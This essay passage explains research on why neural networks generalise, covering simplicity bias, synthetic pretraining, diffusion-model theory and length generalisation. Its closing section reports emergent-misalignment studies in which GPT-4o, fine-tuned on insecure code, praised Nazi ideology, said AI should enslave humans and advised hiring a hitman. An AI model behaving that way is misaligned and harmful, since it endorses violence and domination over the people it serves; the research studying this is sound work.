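K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. A function that appears often in random networks must be simple, as long as the network's design is simple. If a function appears once in 1,000 random networks, at most 999 others can be as common. Anyone who knows the design can list these functions in order and identify this one by its position, which takes about ten bits. The design and those ten bits therefore describe the function completely.

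The bound doesn't guarantee that any function, however simple, is common, because a design that made all 2¹²⁸ functions equally likely would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore had to sample networks to learn that the bias exists and how strong it is. Using a different measure of complexity, they found a similar relationship in a larger convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

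### Whether training adds a bias of its own

Engineers find weights by gradient descent rather than picking them at random, and many researchers had credited gradient descent with finding good solutions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods. They trained a million networks, each from a different random start, to tell odd from even on 10,000 handwritten digits, until each network made no training errors. They then recorded how each network labelled 100 new digits, which can be labelled odd or even in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways.

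Random weights almost never fit 10,000 digits, so Mingard and colleagues couldn't sample networks that did directly. They instead drew a million labellings from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that exactly describes networks with random weights and infinitely wide layers. The trained networks and the random sample had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random sample. Average error was similar, at 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random sample. Other training methods gave similar results, as did tests on photographs of clothing, film reviews and radar data.

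So for these networks the bias was mostly in place before training began. A more direct test supports this. Wilson recounts that Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until some set fitted the training data, a method they called "guess and check". The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. The method suits only small problems. A learner with no bias would need about 10¹⁵ guesses to fit 50 binary labels.

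Changing the batch size or the optimiser produced small but measurable differences, which matter to engineers competing over a percentage point. The gap was larger when Mingard and colleagues used a standard theory of "lazy" training, in which each weight hardly moves. The labellings that this theory produced covered only 65.8% of the networks that gradient descent found. The researchers suspect that the theory's infinitely small training steps caused the gap.

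The tasks were also easy and had only two classes. The Gaussian process does not learn features from the data, so it can agree closely with trained networks only where learned features add little. Language models learn many features, so this experiment is weak evidence that random sampling would describe them.

### What happens when the bias changes

The bias towards simple functions might still be a by-product, and some other property of networks might explain why they generalise. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether generalisation changes with it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found a way to do this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using neurons with the smooth tanh curve instead of ReLU. Drawing the random starting weights from a wider range makes a deep tanh network behave more chaotically and weakens its bias towards simple functions.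 The same change has almost no effect on ReLU networks.

They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 settings of seven switches and tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias did much worse when the target was simple. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on the most complex ones. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the functions that fit the data did no better than chance, since 2⁶⁴ functions fit.

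Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. It still failed because there are so many complex functions, roughly 2ᴷ of complexity K. A bias of 2⁻ᴷ therefore gives each level of complexity about the same total probability. If the bias were, for example, 2 to the power −0.8K, the functions of complexity 100 would together be about 65,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20, and training would nearly always end at a complicated function.

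They also predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks would learn. A function that is wrong in 10% of cases has a chance of 0.9⁶⁴, or about one in 850, of fitting 64 random examples. They multiplied such probabilities by the share of random networks at each level of complexity, and the products matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. This calculation reproduces the difference between the two networks without including gradient descent. The change in bias is therefore a better explanation for the poorer generalisation than the possibility that the wider starting weights disrupted gradient descent.

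In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a set complexity limit. As they raised the limit, the unbiased learner's errors increased steadily, while those of the strongly biased network hardly changed. This directly supports Wilson's claim that a large class of functions does little harm to a learner with a suitable preference.

The experiments on switches are the most convincing because the functions can be counted. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, a wider spread of starting weights and extra layers also made tanh networks generalise worse, but the researchers could estimate only part of the calculation. They also couldn't make the bias much stronger, so they don't know whether existing networks are close to the best setting. They expect that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find.

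### Which parts of the design matter

The difference between tanh and ReLU suggests that a bias towards simple functions isn't inherent to neural networks. Damien Teney and colleagues reached that conclusion in 2024 after measuring the complexity of functions computed by untrained networks of many designs. ReLU neurons favoured simple functions, as did residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals. Transformers get their bias towards simplicity from their components. With other components, Teney and colleagues could build networks that favoured almost any level of complexity.

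A network's architecture also biases what it learns, beyond any preference for simplicity. The three networks in the table above are of similar size and all fitted their training data, yet the convolutional Inception network was 33 percentage points more accurate on new photographs than the fully connected one. Its layers apply the same small filter everywhere in a picture. In Mingard and colleagues' comparison with random sampling, adding a layer that keeps only the strongest signal in each small region cut the error on clothing photographs from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also raised the probability of the most accurate labelling, both in trained networks and in the Gaussian process.

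A network with a bias designed for images can still work well on other data. Goldblum, Wilson and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images by making each column a pixel, and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Wilson's bound, calculated from the networks' training errors, their compressed sizes and the number of cases, came close to their real error rates. This shows that a general preference for simple functions was enough to produce much of their accuracy, though the bias for images may still have reduced it somewhat.

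They also tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. This bias towards simple sequences was stronger in the largest version, with 175 billion weights, than in much smaller ones. The bias could have come from GPT-3's training text, but GPT-2 models with random weights also produced repetitive sequences such as 0101010101 far more often than irregular ones, and training on text strengthened the tendency. Repetition is a very narrow kind of simplicity, so the experiment with untrained models supports a weaker claim than the one with GPT-3.

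Researchers have described part of the bias of transformers more precisely. The *sensitivity* of a function is the average number of inputs that would change its answer if flipped one at a time. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2022 that random transformers favour low-sensitivity functions more strongly than LSTMs, an older type of network. Trained transformers also coped better than LSTMs with wrong labels when the target depended on only a few inputs. In 2024 Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved that a transformer whose answer is sensitive to many parts of a long input occupies an isolated point in weight space. A small change to its weights ruins it, so training is unlikely to settle there. Theorists can therefore derive at least one bias of transformers from their design, without data or training.

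### Simple by which measure?

A function can have low Kolmogorov complexity but high sensitivity. For example, a rule that lights a lamp when an odd number of its 100 switches are on takes one line of code, so it is among the simplest functions of 100 switches by program length. But flipping any switch changes the answer, so its sensitivity is 100, the highest possible, and only one other function shares it. This rule is hard for transformers to learn, which we would expect if they were biased towards low sensitivity but not if they were biased towards short programs.

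The claim that networks prefer simple functions becomes a prediction only once a measure of simplicity is specified. Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how compressible the list of a function's outputs is, and found similar results with several other measures. The measures broadly agreed but differed in which regularities they captured, and the paper left open which of them best captures the regularities of the real world. The agreement is enough to distinguish ordered functions from random ones, as the puzzle about random labels required, but not to predict which of two ordered functions a network will learn.

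A network that learns the simpler rule can still learn the wrong one, even when everyone agrees which rule is simpler. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph of a vehicle below it. In one class the digit was always 0 and the vehicle a car, and in the other the digit was 1 and the vehicle a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied on the digits alone. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the digits among the images, accuracy dropped to chance, although the vehicles still matched the classes.

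Nothing in the training data marked the digit as the wrong clue, so whether using it is a shortcut or correct depends on whether the goal was to detect vehicles or read digits. Simplicity bias therefore helps with new cases from the same source, where both clues still work, but can lead to bad failures on cases from another source, where only one does.

Another reason transformers learn shortcuts is that they do a fixed amount of computation for each symbol they produce. Goldblum and colleagues note that this prevents them from running many short programs that would generalise well, such as programs that repeat a step as often as the input requires. They cite work in which transformers instead learned shortcuts that gave the right answers in training but failed in other cases. A longer rule can therefore be easier for a network to learn than a shorter one, if the shorter one needs more computation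 per symbol than the network can do.

### What had to be measured

Theorists knew before these experiments that networks could memorise. Zhang and colleagues give a short proof that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 weights, far fewer than their networks had. No one had derived how easily gradient descent would find such fits, or how well the same networks would perform when trained on true labels.

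The samples of random networks use no observations of the world, since a researcher can list all 128 settings of seven switches without looking at a real panel. But the results, like the edge-of-stability results on random data, came from computation rather than proof.

Data become necessary when the question is whether the bias suits a task. Valle Pérez and colleagues express the match as a single number. Let P(U) be the probability that a random network fits all m training labels. If training samples the fitting functions in proportion to their probability in random networks, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average error ε on new cases satisfies

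−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

A learner with no bias fits 10,000 binary labels with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and at 99% confidence the bound on its error is 50%, the same as guessing. If bias raises that probability to only 10⁻³⁰⁰, the bound falls to 6.8%. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated this probability, P(U), with Gaussian processes for several networks and image datasets, and the resulting bounds were fairly tight and followed the real errors. Their method requires the labels but no training.

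Sterkenburg and colleagues ask why real labels should suit these networks. They find it of little help to answer that the world is simple, because the main evidence offered for that is the success of machine learning. They suggest that how people collect and sort data may be part of the explanation. For CIFAR-10, for example, people decided that "ship" and "truck" were separate classes, and kept photographs in which a person could tell which was which. A network that preferred similar distinctions would have an advantage there that it might not have with raw, unsorted measurements. They accept that this can't be the whole explanation for text from the internet, where people do little of the sorting.

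## Whether useful biases can be acquired without real-world data

Untrained networks already favour simple functions. Researchers can train a network on data generated by abstract rules, then test it on real data, to find out how much additional useful bias it could gain without observing the world. This experiment comes closer than any other to testing the a priori view directly.

### Learning from invented tables

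The clearest practical success is TabPFN, a network that predicts one column of a table from the others. For example, a hospital could use it on a table with one patient per row to predict which new patients will recover. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained the network entirely on invented tables.

A program generates the tables. For each one, it draws a random diagram of causes and effects, in which arrows connect points without forming a loop. It gives each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network with random weights, a decision tree or a rule that sorts numbers into categories. To make a row, the program feeds random numbers into the points that have no causes, then follows the arrows, applying each function and adding noise at each step. It uses some points as visible columns and another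 as the column to predict. It may then distort columns, round their values or delete entries, because real tables often have such faults.

The program hides some of the answers, and a transformer reads the rest of the table and gives probabilities for the hidden ones. Training adjusts the transformer's weights, table after table, so that it gives the true answers higher probabilities. After about 130 million tables, which took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, the weights stay fixed. Given a real table, the network reads the rows with known answers and predicts the missing answers in a single pass. Hollmann and colleagues call this kind of network a *prior-data fitted network*.

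Suppose a program generates three-switch panels from the earlier prior, which gives half its probability to the counting rules. Among the generated panels that match the five results observed earlier, eight in nine light the lamp at 101. A network trained on enough of the program's panels will therefore minimise its loss by forecasting 8/9 when given those five results. Bayes's rule gives the same answer with this prior, but nobody has to program the rule or list the functions. In general, the network approximates the *posterior predictive distribution*, which averages the forecasts from every process the generator might have used, weighted by how probable each process is given the known rows. The generator therefore defines the prior, and the network learns it through training.

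Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real data sets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores on each data set so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. On the 29 classification problems, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings and took 2.8 seconds. CatBoost, the strongest rival, averaged 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. Given half the training rows, TabPFN matched default CatBoost given all of them. Because of the rescaling, these gaps don't show how much accuracy differed, and CatBoost still won on some data sets. A later version, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5*, also learned from synthetic tables and accepts up to 50,000 rows.

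The original network trained only on synthetic tables, but real tables influenced the generator that produced them. Hollmann and colleagues chose the generator's settings to cover situations they expected in practice, and compared versions by their scores on a separate collection of real data sets. Real tables also contain useful regularities that the generator missed. Anurag Garg and colleagues reported in *Real-TabPFN* (2025) that further training on real tables improved the network's predictions on other real tables.

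### A prior for language

R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) applied a similar idea to language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They started from a Bayesian model that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The model can often find the rule from a few examples because its prior favours short combinations of operations such as recursion and joining strings. But its search is slow, and it can't handle ordinary text.

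McCoy and Griffiths drew about 25,000 languages from a prior of this kind and used them to train a neural network by *meta-learning*. The network starts from initial weights, learns one language from a few strings and is tested on new strings from that language. The procedure then adjusts the initial weights so that the same training would have produced a better test result. After thousands of languages, the initial weights encode much of the prior. On 56 test languages, the network learned from few examples about as well as the Bayesian model, and much better than a network of the same design without meta-learning. It needed at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days.

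They then trained it on about 8.5 million words of recorded English speech to children. Its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses between, was only about half a per cent lower than an ordinary network's. The prior made a large difference with ten examples and very little with millions of words, as the theory of priors predicts.

### Random programs

Both of these generators contain a lot of human knowledge about tables or grammar. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, used much less. He fed random characters through LSTMs with random weights, and fed some of the output through further random LSTMs. The result looks like gibberish, but its characters and patterns recur, so a network can learn to predict it. Universal induction justifies this approach, because running random bits through random computations roughly approximates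 Solomonoff's prior.

Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences and tested them on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible characters gives a loss of 8 bits per character. The transformers did better than this on every data set. On the real data, larger ones did better still, and they also beat a simple model that predicts each character from how often it has followed the last few characters in the same passage. Yet the transformers couldn't solve some trivial problems, such as predicting a string of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse.

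When Bloem trained one of these transformers further on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, it approached its final loss about a million sequences sooner than a network that started from random weights, though both reached a similar loss. Pre-training used 20 million artificial sequences to save those million real ones, so the method is worthwhile only where data is much harder to get than computation, or where many tasks can share the same pre-training.

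Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Solomonoff's prior more directly in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. One network, the generator, writes programs in a tiny language that can express any computation, and a second, the learner, predicts their output. Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator for output that would move the learner's weights along the line of their recent progress. This favours patterns that the learner can learn but hasn't yet mastered. If the reward were the learner's error, the generator could succeed by producing random bytes, which always stay hard to predict.

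The learner's loss on text, images, speech and music fell as a power law in the amount of computation, although neither network had trained on any natural data. Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on random programs, with shorter ones more likely, as in Solomonoff's prior, and these learners improved much more slowly. None of 164 million random programs produced the Fibonacci numbers, whereas the generator found a program for them by its 512th round of training. A learner with limited computing time therefore needs a way to find the useful patterns, as well as a prior that covers every computable one.

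Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure, such as copying and recursion, from contingent information, such as the spelling of particular words. They suggest that the loss on natural data follows

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/D_cᵇ + C/D_uᵍ

where N is the model's size, D_c the amount of contingent information available to it and D_u the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants. Self-play can increase D_u without limit but leaves D_c where it is, so the third term remains however long training lasts. They accept that facts about a particular world have to come from that world. The formula is a proposed explanation that they haven't tested separately, and all their models had fewer than 25 million weights.

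### Brackets and cellular automata before text

Other researchers use artificial data only as a short first stage before ordinary training on text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket is later closed by a matching one. In the most helpful of these languages, pairs of different types can cross, as in ([{])}. To predict the next bracket, the network must keep track of several unfinished pairs at once, much as a reader of "the keys that the man left are missing" must connect "keys" with "are".

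A model with a billion weights trained only on English, using 1.63 billion tokens. An otherwise identical model that first trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. The model trained on brackets also did better overall on tests of grammar, though worse on a few kinds of sentence. In tests on a smaller model, training on too many brackets made it worse at English.

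*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) first trained language models on 164 million tokens of moving patterns on a 12-by-12 grid. A small network with random weights determines each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours, as a fixed rule does in the Game of Life. Each sequence has a different rule, so a model can predict it well only by working out the rule from the earlier frames. The models, which had up to 3 billion weights, then trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Their final perplexity was generally 4% to 6% lower than that of models that had skipped the patterns, and they matched those models' final perplexity with 1.3 to 1.6 times less data. The effect on reasoning was smaller. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

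Most of the benefit came through the attention layers, which select the earlier tokens used for each prediction. Lee and colleagues found that resetting those layers to random values before the second stage removed more of the models' advantage than resetting any other part. Pre-training on the patterns also produced 22 times as many attention heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps models copy and continue patterns of any kind.

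### How much language a child needs

These savings are tiny compared with the gap between the amount of language children hear and the amount language models are trained on. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or about 320,000 to 1.1 million times as many as a child hears by the age of 12. Hu and colleagues likewise put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude. Closing even the smaller gap would take 27 successive reductions by a factor of 1.6, the largest that Lee and colleagues found.

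But the ratio is a poor measure of how much better a child's biases are. Qwen3's training covered 119 languages and dialects, along with programming and specialist knowledge that no child has. Children also see what people are talking about, get replies when they speak and start with whatever the genome provides. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on about 100 million words predicted brain activity during reading nearly as well as models trained on far more. This suggests that much of the extra text adds knowledge rather than basic skill with sentences, although how well a model predicts brain activity is only a rough guide to what it can do.

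### Generic bias or hidden human knowledge

Some useful bias must be generic, because networks first trained only on brackets, automata or random computations later predict real text better than networks without that training. But people who knew a lot about the real tasks designed the programs that generate this synthetic data, so some of the bias may come from their knowledge. For example, linguists had studied nested and crossing structures in human languages for decades before anyone trained a transformer on brackets. Several controls can help to separate the two sources.

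| Control | Explanation it tests | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings instead of structured ones | Any extra training helps | Hu and colleagues |
| Natural text in the first stage | More text would help as much | Hu and colleagues; Lee and colleagues |
| Imitations that match only simple statistics | Symbol frequencies or the scale of the weights are enough | Hu and colleagues; Lee and colleagues |
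| Random programs for a universal machine | The generator has to suit the task | Bloem; Cowsik and colleagues |
| Very different kinds of test data | The generator happens to suit one domain | Bloem; Cowsik and colleagues |
| Settings fixed without using real data | Tuning carries in knowledge of the task | None of these |

Random strings, which contain no regularity to learn, made the later training on English worse. Imitations of the bracket language that kept the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples were less useful than the bracket language itself, so the long-range rule matters. An initial stage of natural text also helped less than brackets or automata. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the automata helped more even though the natural text had ten times as many tokens, 1.6 billion in total. The models were then trained on billions more tokens of text, so the first 1.6 billion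 added little that was new.

Comparisons between domains show that some of the useful bias is specific to the domain. Web text benefited most from the more complex automata and code from simpler ones, in line with how well each kind of data compresses. In experiments by Cowsik and colleagues, a hand-designed grammar was better than self-play as preparation for text and code, but much worse for images, music and speech. Choosing the best generator therefore requires knowing something about the target domain.

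None of the four studies in the table used the last control listed there, and neither did Hollmann and colleagues when they designed TabPFN. Cowsik and colleagues, for example, chose learning rates and other settings by the loss on web text and DNA, and they acknowledge that this lets in some information. Picking the best of k versions conveys at most log₂ k bits. Hu and colleagues compared four formal languages, four lengths of training and four vocabulary sizes, which makes at most 64 combinations, or six bits, too few to contain much English grammar. The choice of which languages to compare probably contributed more information, but nobody has measured how much.

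In a better experiment, one team would fix the generator and every setting before another team chose the test domains. Comparing the result with those from many randomly chosen generators of similar complexity would show how much the first team's judgement contributed.

Even a success there wouldn't prove mathematically that the bias is useful. People can write a generator without observing the world, but they have to test the trained network on real data to learn whether the world contains the same patterns. The transfer also isn't trivial just because people chose the generator. The rule for matching brackets fits in a line or two and mentions no English words, yet learning it first reduced the English the model needed by about half a billion tokens.

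## Whether generalisation can be predicted before it is observed

With a complete theory, researchers could have predicted that training on brackets and automata helps with English. How close theorists are to such a theory depends on what they want to predict. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on last year's customer emails. It may want to know how often the chatbot will make mistakes on new emails of the same kind, or how it will handle emails unlike any in the training data, such as much longer ones. Or it may worry that narrow training will change how the chatbot behaves in general, for example that learning to write brisk refusals will make it brusque about everything else.

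### Average error on more of the same data

Theory has made the most progress in predicting average error. The bound from Valle Pérez and colleagues tracks a network's actual error and can be computed without training the network, and scaling laws let engineers estimate a large model's loss from the losses of small ones. Simon and colleagues expect their mechanics of learning to consist mostly of predictions like these, about aggregate statistics in typical cases.

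Average error misses much of what people want to know about a network that makes images. *Diffusion models*, which many image generators use, learn to remove random noise added to training images. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to remove a little of it. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, distinguish novelty, which means not copying the training images, from fidelity, which means resembling real images. Neither is enough alone, because a network that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty and one that copies its training set has high fidelity.

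Before training a diffusion model on 2,048 small photographs, Marion and Wu used published theory to draw the curves they expected. They expected the statistical distance between generated and real images to fall until the network began to memorise, and then to rise. Instead it fell, rose and fell again. They don't know why, and they did not see this pattern in similar experiments on ImageNet. The distance was also nearly the same whether they measured it from the training photographs or from unseen ones, even as the network went from making new pictures to copying its training photographs. Comparing the two distances can't reveal copying, because both sets of photographs come from the same source and copies of one set are therefore statistically close to the other.

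### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, predict much more than an average. Their theory gives the particular picture that a network will produce from a particular sample of noise. It starts from a puzzle, which is that a network that did its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. At each step, such a network would move the noisy image towards every training image, giving the i-th one a weight proportional to

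exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the noisy image and the i-th training image, and σ² is the variance of the remaining noise. (The full formula also rescales the training images.) Suppose the squared distances to two training images are 90 and 100. The nearer image has 1.65 times the weight of the other when σ² is 10, and 148 times when σ² is 1. Moving towards the nearer image increases its weight further, so the process ends with an exact copy of it.

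Two biases prevent convolutional networks from doing this. *Locality* means that the change to each pixel depends only on the patch of pixels around it. *Translation symmetry* means that the network applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible noise removal under each restriction. With symmetry alone, a network would produce training images shifted up, down or sideways. With locality alone, each patch would move towards a patch from the same place in some training image, but distant patches could follow different images. With both, each patch could move towards a patch from anywhere in any training image. The weights are calculated with the same formula as before, but comparing patches instead of whole images.

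The finished picture is a mosaic, in which each pixel matches the central pixel of the training patch most similar to its surroundings. In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, the training set has one black image and one white image. The only condition on a finished picture is then that each pixel has the majority colour of the three-by-three patch centred on it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre. If the edges wrap round, a picture 32 pixels wide can be divided into 16 pairs of columns, with each pair either black or white. Stripes alone therefore allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pictures, all but two of them new.

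To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained convolutional networks on four collections of small images and gave the theory and each network the same 100 samples of noise. They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in the network's pixels that the prediction accounts for. These are the median values for one of their designs, a simple stack of convolutional layers called a ResNet:

| Training images | r² of the theory | r² if the network had copied training images |
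|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so the network can add a leg without information about how many the picture already has.

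The theory agrees less well with networks that have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other and which many image generators use. For one such network, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying. The network often turned the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object, and Kamb and Ganguli don't have a quantitative account of how it did this. The assumption of translation symmetry also failed in one case, which they discovered by comparing both versions of the theory with a trained *U-Net*, a network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again. On faces, the U-Net agreed better with the version that assumes only locality. Its layers can detect where each pixel is, which is useful for faces because eyes and mouths appear in similar places.

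The theory doesn't specify the size of the patches. Kamb and Ganguli measured it by comparing trained networks with the theory at a range of patch sizes and choosing the best match at each step. The best size shrinks as the noise disappears, and they write that they have "no a-priori method" for predicting it. The theory therefore predicts the pictures only when it is given the patch sizes. Its agreement with the networks is still not trivial, since one number per step can't encode the 3,072 colour values in each of 100 photographs.

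Researchers disagree about where the locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it is a statistical property of the images. If they are right, theorists might be able to calculate the patch sizes before training. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, think neither the data nor locality is a sufficient explanation. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and started each from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, made fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times, so that each pixel depends on a wider area, mostly copied the training faces. One that shrinks it twice produced distorted faces. With fewer channels, and so less capacity, the standard design produced blurred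 faces, although each pixel still depended on the same area.

Levine and Weiss also prove that a much simpler, linear network generates pictures that follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training images, which anyone can calculate without training the network. But a linear network is too simple to make good pictures. For example, if the data form three separate clusters, it produces a single cloud.

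### Which algorithms extend to longer inputs

Kamb and Ganguli's noise samples came from the same source as the noise used in training. Transformers, however, often receive inputs longer than any in their training data, and whether they still perform well depends on the task. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed a rule that predicts success on tasks that a simple program can solve in RASP-L, a restricted programming language.

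*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned this conjecture into a theorem, using a related language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program has no loops, but it can count the positions so far at which some condition holds, and it can add, subtract and compare such counts. To decide whether a string has more ones than zeros (the majority task), a program counts both and compares the totals, which works for strings of any length. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can decide whether the number of ones is odd (the parity task).

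Their theorem is about an idealised learner that fits every input up to half its maximum length and picks nearly the simplest transformer that does so. Simplicity depends on the number of layers, the precision of the arithmetic and the size of the weights, among other things. If some transformer below a fixed limit of complexity can do the task at every length, the learner has only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain. The argument resembles the one behind the PAC bound, with longer inputs eliminating the bad rules.

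Other tasks need more complexity as the inputs grow. Copying a random string of 1,000 bits, for example, requires the network to carry 1,000 bits from the first half of its text to the second. Huang and colleagues proved that their limited transformers can carry only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the length. Doubling the string therefore requires the network to carry 1,000 more bits but raises its capacity by only a fixed amount. Copying is easier when no symbol appears twice, because the network can find the current symbol in the original and output the one that followed it.

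Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs on majority and copying without repeats, but failed on parity and copying with repeats. The researchers also tested transformers on 17 simple formal languages. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers found C-RASP programs, and failed on the four for which they proved that no such program exists. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern in models trained on lengths up to 200 and tested on lengths up to 500.

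This is a prediction because we can find out whether a C-RASP program exists without training a network. But some of the evidence for it was already known. Years before the theorem, researchers had found that transformers struggle with parity, and most of the test tasks came from earlier experiments. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes a proof that no algorithm can compute such a length for C-RASP programs in general, although the paper obtains a better result for inputs measured by their compressed size.

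The prediction also applies to only one kind of network. LSTMs did well on all 17 languages. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that repeat the same layers more times for harder problems. These generalised to longer inputs on parity, copying and addition better than the alternatives did. Predicting success on longer inputs therefore requires knowing the network's design as well as the exact rule for the task. We can write down that rule for parity, but nobody can do so for a helpful reply to a customer.

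### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known case of narrow training changing a model's general behaviour came as a surprise. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. But it also began to praise Nazi ideology, claim that AI should enslave humans and advise a user who was fed up with her husband to hire a hitman.

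Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. They measured it with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. They caution that these rates may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

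Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of model for comparison. One learned from secure code, and one learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of the three showed similar broad misalignment. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. They suggest that the important difference is the intent implied by the examples. They also found the effect in a model never trained as an assistant, so the effect doesn't require such training.

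*Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish, reports that AI safety experts failed to predict the result in a preregistered survey taken before the experiments. This is a second-hand account, but Betley and colleagues also write that their findings surprised researchers in the field. Their first paper on the effect, *Emergent Misalignment*, lists how to predict it as an open question.

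Later explanations concern which solution training is more likely to produce. A model can fit the 6,000 examples by learning only to write insecure code, or by becoming harmful in general. The second solution may be a smaller change to the network, even though it looks more complicated to a person, because the network already represents harmful characters from its training text. Betley and colleagues cite several studies that support this idea. In one, researchers found an internal feature for a "toxic persona" that became stronger when a model was trained on insecure code, and that was then active on questions unrelated to coding. According to Intelligibberish, other researchers compared the two solutions and found that the general one had lower loss and withstood disturbances better, and that separate training runs arrived at the same internal representation of it.

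If training does tend to produce the general solution, changing its details shouldn't easily produce the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow data set. They found no strong run that fitted the examples equally well and behaved better on other topics. This is consistent with the explanation, but testing a few schedules can't rule out that another method would find a narrow solution.

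These explanations came after the discovery. Like the account of shortcut learning, they can be used to predict generalisation only if someone can tell beforehand which solution is simpler for the network. Researchers have since produced broad misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. Anyone who knew about the insecure code result could have guessed these later results by analogy, without a theory.

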